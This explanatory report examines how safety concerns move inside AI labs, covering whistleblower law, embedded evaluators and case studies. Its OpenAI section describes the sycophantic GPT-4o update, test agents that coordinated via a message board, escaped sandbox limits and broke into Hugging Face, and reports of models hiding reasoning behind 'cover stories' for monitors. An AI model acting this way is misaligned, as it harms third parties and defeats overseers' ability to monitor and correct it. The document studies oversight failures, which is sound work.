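Hard evidence is running short in at least one area, according to the same log. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its latest model had not reached a particular level of AI research ability, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Since the experts who write the official assessment also rely on judgment, an executive can't reasonably dismiss a researcher's worry merely because it is subjective.

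### What California requires

Kodama and Chen (2026), who work at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, set out the main legal duties in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff. These duties also give the firmest outline of the routes at Google DeepMind, because Google is subject to the California law and has signed the European code. Google must publish a safety framework and give its risk staff an anonymous reporting channel, but the law lets it choose which committee hears a concern and who decides.

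California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The act's special whistleblower protections cover California employees responsible for assessing or managing risk, which would normally include a safety researcher but probably not a product engineer who happens to notice something odd.

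A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for disclosing information if she has reasonable cause to believe it shows that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She can tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate.

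Large developers must also run an internal process for anonymous reports of the same dangers and violations. The employee need only believe in good faith that her information points to one. The company must update her every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses. An executive at a large lab therefore can't lawfully keep a qualifying report from the board for more than about three months.

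The two standards of belief don't quite match. An employee can honestly believe something without having grounds that would convince a court. She could then properly use the anonymous process, but if her employer worked out who she was, she would not be protected without those grounds.

A separate California law forbids retaliation against any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, so Kodama and Chen give breaches of a published safety policy as an example of what any employee in California may report. Staff can identify a breach more easily when the framework's promises are precise, because there is less room to argue over what they meant.

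An employee's legal protection may also depend on which document contains the promise. OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, and says that the Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. An employee who reported a broken promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework might not be protected by the law, though she could still rely on OpenAI's own policy. New York's RAISE Act, which is similar to SB 53, takes effect at the start of 2027.

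### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. They agreed to let staff challenge decisions about risk, to maintain channels for raising concerns, and to tell workers every year how the company protects whistleblowers. They also agreed to keep their risk staff independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. The studies of loan officers' pay suggest that these incentives could matter a good deal.

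Signatories may not retaliate against someone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models if she has reasonable grounds to believe it is true. She doesn't have to allege that the company broke a rule. Kodama and Chen mention no European equivalent of the monthly updates California requires.

In January 2026, they expected employees with contracts under EU law to gain enforceable protection that August through the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which mainly covers breaches of the law. In the European appendix to its policy, OpenAI promises to protect good-faith reports of potential breaches even when it is unclear how the law applies. It adds that going public is protected only in limited cases, for example when the authorities failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. A researcher with an American contract would gain little from the directive.

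### When there is no breach and no measurement

How far can our researcher get on these routes? Suppose she finds the model odd at first and can't say why. Later she suspects it has learned to recognise the lab's tests, but she can't prove it.

| Route | What it is for | "The model seems odd" | "It recognises our tests" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation with her manager | Anything | Yes | Yes |
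| OpenAI's Compliance team or Integrity Line | Possible harm that needs more attention | Probably | Yes |
| Comments on an Anthropic Risk Report | Weaknesses and gaps in the assessment | Perhaps | Yes |
| Anthropic's noncompliance reports | Possible breaches of its policy | No | Only if it also suggests a breach |
| California's anonymous process | A specific and substantial danger, or a violation of SB 53 | Almost certainly not | Doubtful |
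| Reports to authorities under the EU code | Systemic risks, with reasonable grounds | Probably not | Perhaps |

The legal rows are based only on the wording of the law, which a court might read differently. In California, the main obstacle is the word "specific", because a tacit concern is almost by definition not specific. Even the second suspicion shows only that the lab's evidence of safety may be unreliable, which does not establish that there is a danger.

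She could present her concern as an allegation of rule-breaking. If the company published a statement that relied on tests it had reason to distrust, she might argue that the statement was misleading and so violated SB 53. But she would be accusing her colleagues of something she may not believe they did, and risking the "troublemaker" label that Milliken's interviewees feared. A procedure designed for accusations is of little use to a researcher who wants colleagues to look at something again.

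Legal protection should arguably require more than unease, because protecting every hunch would also protect careless reports, and some employees might use the protection to fend off a bad performance review. But this means the strongest rights, such as monthly updates and a guaranteed report to directors, apply to concerns that are already fairly concrete. OpenAI's broader policy accepts vaguer concerns, but Compliance decides how far up they go.

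### Reviewers inside the labs

In autumn 2026, both companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this. Outsiders used to test a finished model shortly before release, but some dangers arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. The danger also depends on the company's procedures and norms, which an outsider can't learn by testing a model. Apollo is an evaluator and stands to gain from such arrangements.

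Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with that team. It doesn't pay METR and can't veto publication, though it can ask for certain kinds of information to be removed.

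Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work full-time inside large banks. The comparison also fits soft information, because an evaluator down the corridor can read the transcripts with our researcher, ask what bothers her and learn over several months how often her hunches are right. The researcher doesn't need to allege a breach or go through her manager. It is unclear how many such conversations six people can have.

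SB 53 may not protect an employee who discusses a concern with an outside nonprofit. The act lists the people a covered employee can safely disclose information to, and an outside nonprofit doesn't appear to be among them. Anthropic's encouragement to talk would help her in a dispute, but it doesn't give her a statutory right.

Besides METR, Anthropic has evaluators from Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees and report incidents, but there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it. Anthropic is paying Accenture for the work, although Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator who depends on a lab's money has some of the same reasons to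 soften bad news as the lab's own managers.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. METR, for example, will begin by looking for misbehaviour in a single large training run.

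*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule helps keep one employee's mistaken remark out of a public report. But Apollo would be least able to independently establish a tacit concern that nobody can prove, so the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

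*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week review of the company's alignment tests, beginning in early December. OpenAI may request redactions in the public report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee directly. If a researcher tells Transluce about a doubt she has about one of those tests, and Transluce is convinced, it could pass the doubt to the board without going through any of her managers. This works only for doubts within the pilot's scope. Transluce says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant more.

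### How often people use these routes

Anthropic has to document reports of noncompliance, and SB 53 should produce quarterly records at every large developer. The labs therefore probably have some figures on these reports, but none is known to publish them.

The closest substitute for data on how often internal channels work is a collection of 22 cases that AIWI selected from more than 70 it reviewed. Six involve named whistleblowers, all of whom tried internal channels first. The other 16 involve people who spoke to journalists anonymously between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI says the internal channels in each of those 16 cases were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. The collection can't show how often the channels work, because an employee whose concern the company resolved has little reason to call a journalist. Several of the named cases also come from companies such as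 Facebook and Tesla, whose internal channels may be quite different from an AI lab's.

In one of its cases, AIWI reports that OpenAI's security team gave a customised version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, documents and email, and used it to work out which employees had seen information that later leaked to the press. This may affect how far staff trust the anonymous routes. The Integrity Line is a separate system, and tracing a leak isn't the same as unmasking someone who reports a concern internally, but an anxious employee may not be sure of the difference.

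Even complete figures for the formal channels would miss most of what matters. OpenAI wants staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion first, and nobody counts how often a researcher mentions something odd to her team lead and he tells her not to worry.

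## What happened to early warnings in known AI lab cases?

A few warnings inside OpenAI are nevertheless publicly documented. The company itself described some, after a bad update to ChatGPT in 2025 and a break-in by its own AI agents in 2026. Journalists and a former director have described others. Most of the warnings reached somebody with the power to act on them. The break-in is the only case with good evidence that people lower down knew something their leaders needed to know but didn't.

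### An update that felt slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, had seen by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published that week, gives an unusually frank account of what staff had noticed before the launch.

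OpenAI checked such updates in several ways. Automated tests covered personality and skills such as maths and coding. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. An A/B test measured whether a small number of users preferred the update to the old version. OpenAI's own experienced model designers also spent time talking to the model, which staff called "vibe checks". They knew the company's written standards for model behaviour well and used their own judgment about whether the update met them. Their assessments are among the clearest examples of soft information in a lab's published documents.

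The automated tests of OpenAI's update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy (flattery of the user), and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. The people in charge of the launch had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". They launched it, and OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

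So the testers' concern reached the people who made the decision, who gave it less weight than the numbers. Senior officers at the Argentine bank likewise had a loan officer's grades in front of them but relied on the accounts. But OpenAI doesn't say how many levels of management separated the testers from the people who decided. The two groups may have worked in the same room, in which case hierarchical distance had nothing to do with the decision.

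Some of the meaning may have been lost earlier, when the testers put their impression into words. A decision-maker who hears that a model seems "slightly off" doesn't know what to check. If a tester had said that the model praised bad ideas, a colleague could have tested that in an afternoon. The researchers studying emotional reliance might also have recognised the complaint, if they had heard about it.

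Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* makes the warning sound firmer than OpenAI's own account does. It reports that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the version felt off, while OpenAI attributes the concern to "some expert testers". An objection from the responsible team ought to count for more than a remark by some testers. Four employees also told reporters that users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The objection may already have softened by the time of the launch decision, or only when OpenAI wrote its public account.

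The user data didn't really contradict the testers. People tend to like flattery, so a flattering model was likely to do well in an A/B test whether or not the testers were right. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it now thinks helped cause the problem, and then judged the update partly by whether users liked it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust its automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks. The decision-makers may have respected their testers but wrongly believed they had strong evidence against the testers' concerns.

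Testers' sense that an update feels off should count for less the more often they have it about updates that turn out fine. OpenAI hasn't published the real rates, but suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers complain about 80 percent of faulty updates and 20 percent of sound ones. A complaint then raises the chance of a fault from 10 percent to about 31 percent. Passing an A/B test shouldn't lower that estimate if a flattering model would pass anyway. If testers instead complain about 60 percent of sound updates, a complaint raises the chance only to about 13 percent. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and outsiders don't know whether testers thought the others felt off as well.

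There was also a case for launching. Unlike NASA with a shuttle, OpenAI could withdraw the update within days, and real use is sometimes the quickest way to learn whether a vague unease is justified. But some people were already asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and a few days of bad encouragement could do them lasting harm. OpenAI admits that it hadn't paid enough attention to this kind of use.

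After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also said staff should be critical of metrics that conflict with hands-on testing. It didn't say how strong a tester's feeling would have to be to block a launch, or who would decide.

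OpenAI's account is good evidence that expert testers had doubts and that the company launched anyway, because OpenAI had little reason to invent a warning that made its own decision look worse. It is weaker evidence of how strongly the testers expressed those doubts, since they haven't published their own account.

### Six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left messages for one another, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that includes what its staff had noticed beforehand:

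| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | OpenAI doesn't say |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking test, and found that agents were using a message board and moving around the network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
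| 5–6 July | After an internal system failed, responders found that an intruder had taken control of it | They took the system offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and brought up a replacement |
| 7 July | Leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents hadn't grasped that the agents were communicating | Hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI didn't know that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face | The tests continued |
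| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to evidence that OpenAI's own agents were involved | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

Even after the break-in, OpenAI was slow to suspect its agents. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI took three more days to discover that it was responsible.

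The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were getting onto the internet. One team at OpenAI knew, but the company hasn't said which team it was, whom it told, or whether its members thought the behaviour was serious. They may have reported it to a manager who left it out of a summary, dealt with it inside their own project, or mentioned it to colleagues in security who had more urgent work. Each of these would call for a different remedy, and the public record doesn't show which one happened.

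Anyone with access to the logs could confirm the team's observation that an agent had been somewhere it wasn't supposed to go. It was harder to say what this meant. Somebody who had watched such agents for weeks might have sensed that they would keep looking for ways out, while a stranger reading the same logs might have seen a minor bug.

The judgment on 27 June counts against the idea that the remedy is to leave decisions to the people closest to the facts. The on-call staff had looked into the alert and knew about the message board, but still advised letting the test run. OpenAI doesn't explain their reasoning. One plausible guess is that the staff expected agents in a hacking test, with some of their safeguards deliberately switched off, to behave like hackers. Mulloy and his colleagues at NASA had come to see damaged O-rings as normal over years of successful flights, and something similar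 may have happened here in weeks.

On-call work may encourage this kind of mistake, because the person on duty has to decide whether one alert is urgent enough to interrupt other people's work. She will probably consider it less urgent if she thinks it is the first of its kind. A responder who knew about the late-May sightings would have recognised the June alert as part of a series. OpenAI doesn't say whether anybody on duty that day knew about them.

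The clearest loss of information came after 27 June, when responders knew about the message board. According to OpenAI, on 5 and 6 July neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. These leaders were in charge of the kind of work the responders had done, so the information was lost fairly close to its source.

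"Not apparent" could mean several things. Perhaps nobody told the leaders, which would be filtering. Perhaps somebody wrote it in a record that the leaders didn't have time to read, which would be a problem of limited attention. Or the leaders may have seen a mention of agents exchanging notes and thought it was a curiosity, which would be a failure to convey what the responders understood. It is also unclear whether the same people handled the June alert and the July outage. If they were different people, the information may have been lost between shifts before it could reach any leader.

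The missing fact probably mattered. If the July outage was an ordinary break-in, staff needed to find and fix the weakness, which they did quickly. They also told the company that made the software. But agents that share what they learn can look for another weakness together, so fixing one is much less reassuring. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. A leader who had understood how the agents were cooperating would have had a better reason to delay the restart.

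That is an inference, and she might have restarted the tests anyway. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". As with the shuttle inquiries, hindsight may make these signals look clearer than they were, and OpenAI hasn't said how many other alerts its staff rightly dismissed that June.

OpenAI partly blames the fact that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the traditional types of safety or security incident, and says that recognising it can take several specialist teams. A security engineer sees an intruder in a computer system, while an alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what their developers intend, sees a model cheating on a test. Each might think the other should handle it. If that is what happened, the information was lost between teams as much as on the way up, and removing a layer of management wouldn't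 have prevented this. OpenAI has since begun to write rules for when staff must escalate such behaviour.

The evidence for May and June is weaker than the evidence for July. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' conduct, but Forlini notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI is the only source for who noticed what before then. It wrote its report while lawyers were helping with the response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company that same week and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI therefore had reason to be careful about what it said its leaders knew. Those documents may eventually show whether anyone passed the May observation on.

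### Two emails about monitoring

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with a broader concern that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The newspaper's reporters saw the emails.

The newspaper says the executives ignored the two employees, but it also reports that executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. So somebody apparently read the emails, understood the request and put the release date first. The employees had written the warning themselves and sent it straight to the top, so managers in between couldn't filter it, but the executives had a competing priority.

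OpenAI responded that it does its best to maintain safety and takes reports and concerns seriously, according to a Korean account of the story (이, 2026, *NYT “오픈AI가 가장 심각”…직원이 AI 보안문제 경고했지만 묵살?*). We can't tell from this whether executives changed anything after reading the emails.

The two employees seem to have been worried about the right thing. OpenAI says in its technical report that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made after the event. Somebody would still have had to act on the alert, and the on-call staff in June had an alert too.

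It is harder to know how convincing the warnings were at the time. An employee could complain about inadequate monitoring at any AI lab in almost any month. An executive would want to know what the present monitoring missed, what better monitoring would cost and how long it would delay the tests. Without the full emails, outsiders can't tell whether anybody asked these questions or whether the employees answered them.

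No public evidence connects the two employees with the team that saw agents on the internet in late May, and in a company as large as OpenAI, they may never have met. Either warning would have made the other more persuasive. An executive who had been told that nobody was watching the tests properly should have been more alarmed to hear that agents were escaping from them, and the team in May might have raised its concern more forcefully if it had known how little monitoring there was.

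### A dozen employees and a threshold

The next concern was about a user of a model, so it is only indirectly comparable to a researcher's concern about the model itself. In June 2025, according to The Decoder, an automated system at OpenAI flagged posts in which a ChatGPT user had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and escalated them to staff. In February 2026, the user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

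About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police about a user's violent ChatGPT logs, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account. The police later confirmed that the company contacted them after the Tumbler Ridge attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

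The accounts differ on who decided not to alert the police. Christian writes in *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* that employees urged leaders to do so and the leaders chose not to. In Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026), the dozen employees debated the question and decided against it themselves. All three outlets relied on the same Wall Street Journal report. In most versions the concern reached leaders, but by Fortune's wording it may have gone no further than the people who first discussed it.

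OpenAI's reason for not contacting the police is clearer. It refers a user to the police if there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it said that it had found no credible or imminent planning, according to The Republic. A user can be frightening without meeting either condition. Somebody who had read several days of these conversations might have become convinced that the writer was dangerous, yet have had no date, place or plan to show that the threshold was met. Her position would have been close to that of the loan officer who is sure that a shopkeeper is honest.

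A strict threshold for referring users to police helps avoid reporting people who write about violence because they are angry or writing a thriller, nearly all of whom will never hurt anyone. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* reports that OpenAI told a Canadian newspaper that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. Edelson is a law firm that criticises OpenAI over the case, so it had no reason to make the company's argument for it.

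But some of the dozen people who had looked at this conversation thought it was different. Leaders could have treated their opinion as a reason to look harder or make an exception, without reporting every violent conversation. It isn't public whether OpenAI's rule allowed exceptions, or how long the leaders spent on the case.

One terrible outcome can't show whether the employees' judgment was generally better than the rule. It is also unknown whether a call to the police in June would have prevented the attack the following February. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April 2026, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

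### What reached the board

Boards get most of their information from executives, so a concern can reach the executives and stop there. The best-known complaint about this comes from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. He was back within days, and Toner left the board that month.

In a May 2024 interview on the podcast The TED AI Show, Toner said that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. She also said that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they had practically no way to know how well those processes worked. According to Toner, two executives came to the board in the autumn of 2023 with complaints about Altman that they hadn't felt comfortable sharing before, and sent supporting screenshots.

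Altman said he disagreed with her recollection. Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after the dispute, replied that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the events and concluded that the old board didn't dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. That conclusion doesn't settle whether Altman's reports to the old board about safety processes were accurate, since the directors could have lost trust in him without thinking that any product was dangerous. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check what WilmerHale found about those reports.

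It's also possible that executives didn't think ChatGPT's launch was important enough to mention to the board, since it put a chat window on a model much like those OpenAI already offered and the company presented it as a research preview. If so, they still failed to inform the board, but it was an honest mistake. A board that asks to hear about important launches will always depend on someone else's judgment of which ones are important.

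If Toner is right, very little of this concerned soft information. A launch date and the existence of a safety check are easy to state and verify. The directors struggled because they had no independent way to find out which facts they were missing until the two executives were willing to talk.

OpenAI staff took worries about the company's security directly to top leaders and the board, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some employees had begun raising the problem internally before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They argued that foreign governments could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. For example, anyone at the company with access to its code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work.

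This was a specific complaint, and a director could have had somebody check it. Some of the employees still came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI told reporters that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work separate, under strict controls. AsiaOne also reports that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. That move may mean the employees were right about the problem, or OpenAI may have been reacting to the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks earlier.

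The sources spoke after federal agents had charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Former employees said they weren't surprised, but people often say that in hindsight. Still, five people are unlikely to have invented years of complaints, and one of the earlier warnings is on record elsewhere.

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages. Executives told staff and the board that April, but didn't tell the public or federal law enforcement, according to Newser's *OpenAI kept mum after hacker stole its secrets*. Fortune (2024) reports that the breach led one employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, to send the board a memo saying that the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him the following spring, and has denied that the memo was the reason.

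Such disputes probably affect what other employees do, whoever is right. In October 2026, three more people said that OpenAI had fired them for being outspoken about safety. The company says they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A colleague deciding whether to write to a director can't easily tell which side to believe, and may keep quiet to be safe.

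Every case here comes from OpenAI, and most became public because something went wrong or somebody fell out with management. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests, but outsiders know much less about who noticed what inside those companies. The table's last column grades the evidence about how each concern moved through OpenAI, not whether the concern was justified.

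| Concern | Form | How far it travelled | Likeliest mechanism | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The GPT-4o update felt off | Experts' impression | To the people who decided on the launch | They trusted test results and user data more | Strong, because OpenAI admits it |
| Agents were getting onto the internet, late May | Checkable observation with an uncertain meaning | Unknown beyond one team | Unknown | Weak, since OpenAI says so little |
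| Agents were moving around the network, 27 June | Security alert and responders' findings | To on-call staff | Misjudgment on the spot, perhaps because hacking looked normal in a hacking test | Fair for the decision, weak for the reason |
| Agents were communicating, early July | Known fact whose importance was hard to judge | Not to the leaders of incident response | Lost between responders and leaders, or between teams | Fairly strong for the gap, weak for the cause |
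| OpenAI wasn't monitoring its tests properly | Emails | To top executives | Executives put the release date first | Fairly strong, because reporters saw the emails |
| A ChatGPT user might be violent | Judgment from reading conversations | To leaders, on most accounts | The case didn't meet a fixed threshold | Fair, from one newspaper's reporting and OpenAI's statements |
| Security was too lax | Specific complaints and a memo | To executives and the board | Management put speed first, according to employees | Fair for the path, weak for the motive |
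| The board lacked facts about launches and safety processes | Facts that executives could have reported | Not reliably to the board, according to Toner | Executives withheld them or thought them unimportant | Disputed |

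## Are safety concerns lost on the way up, or heard and overruled?

Most of the known warnings at OpenAI reached somebody who could have acted on them. This may mean that the bank studies are a poor guide to AI labs, and that the real problem is that leaders understand a concern and go ahead anyway. Others doubt that the problem is so serious, because top researchers have leverage over their employers that no loan officer ever had. The resignations, dismissals and cancelled launch of autumn 2026 gave each side new evidence.

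### Fading on the way up

A leader can be frightened of AI in general without knowing what a researcher has seen in a particular model. A chief executive might think there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction and still not know that last week's safety test was unreliable because the model recognised it as a test. He needs to know that to decide on a launch. OpenAI had a gap of this kind before the Hugging Face break-in, when its responders knew about the agents' message board but the leaders of incident response hadn't grasped its importance.

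In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. Several said that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks are. If they are right, the executives are missing something their staff know, rather than understanding the concern and rejecting it.

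The part of a concern that doesn't reach executives may be tacit. According to Mills, researchers say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An executive can read this in a summary and treat it as one more known problem. A researcher who has caught a model doing it, and who wonders how often she has missed it, may be much more alarmed, and it would be hard to convey why in a summary.

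But people who disagree with their boss often conclude that the boss doesn't understand. The executives may have the same facts and weigh them differently. Some of the employees who spoke to Axios also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is a complaint about priorities.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October is harder to classify. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, so he knew better than most how the company put what its staff learned into writing. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) notes that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Bot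 Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems get more capable.

Hurry could easily make concerns get lost. A researcher with two days before a launch may never look into an odd transcript, and her manager may skim whatever she writes. But Robinson's argument doesn't depend on concerns getting lost this way, and somebody at OpenAI chooses the pace. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

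### Understood and overruled

Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies the oversight of AI, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." This is the opposite of what we would expect if worry faded on the way up. Marks was writing in a personal capacity, in response to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI.

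Coxon thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, but for different reasons. As Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), he said that OpenAI's staff hadn't "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were locked in a race. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed that the danger was real and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, but neither he nor Coxon described a warning that had failed to reach leadership.

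Marks attributes the companies' persistence to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In September, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Both companies had paused some training to investigate their models' unauthorised actions, but OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

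An older example at OpenAI is Jan Leike, who led its work on alignment. He resigned in May 2024 after disagreeing with its leadership about priorities "for quite some time", according to Fortune (2024), and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He ran a team and argued with the leaders himself, so no managers in between could have weakened his message. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring in 2026 seem to have had the same experience.

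A leader can overrule a safety concern without being greedy, because she may believe that stopping would be more dangerous. Suppose she puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent if her lab is the first to build a very powerful system and at 3 percent if a rival is (these numbers are invented). If she also expects the rival to get there first if she stops, carrying on looks safer to her, even though she fully accepts that her own lab's work is dangerous. She could sincerely call for the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for such a slowdown, and Sam Altman has backed the plan.

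But this argument depends on an accurate estimate of the lab's own risk. If a researcher suspects that the model has learned to recognise the safety tests, the true figure might be 5 percent rather than 2. The leader would then do better to stop, but she will only know that if the researcher's suspicion reaches her and she believes it. So a leader can hear the general concern and overrule it because a more specific one got lost. I think this is the most important connection between the two explanations, and people who argue publicly over which is right tend to miss it.

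Marks was writing about concern over AI in general, and senior staff may worry more simply because people who were already worried joined the labs early. So his observation doesn't show that senior staff know what the people testing the latest model have noticed.

The companies deny that they put speed first. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed a recent model's pre-training to improve security. After the company's stock market debut, Amodei said that it wouldn't speed up training or deployment unless it was confident enough that its models were safe, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). The delay is better evidence than the promises because it costs money, though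 Anthropic didn't tell Axios how long it lasted.

### Researchers who can say no

The best AI researchers are harder to replace than loan officers, and so scarce that competition for them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes the influence this gives them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.

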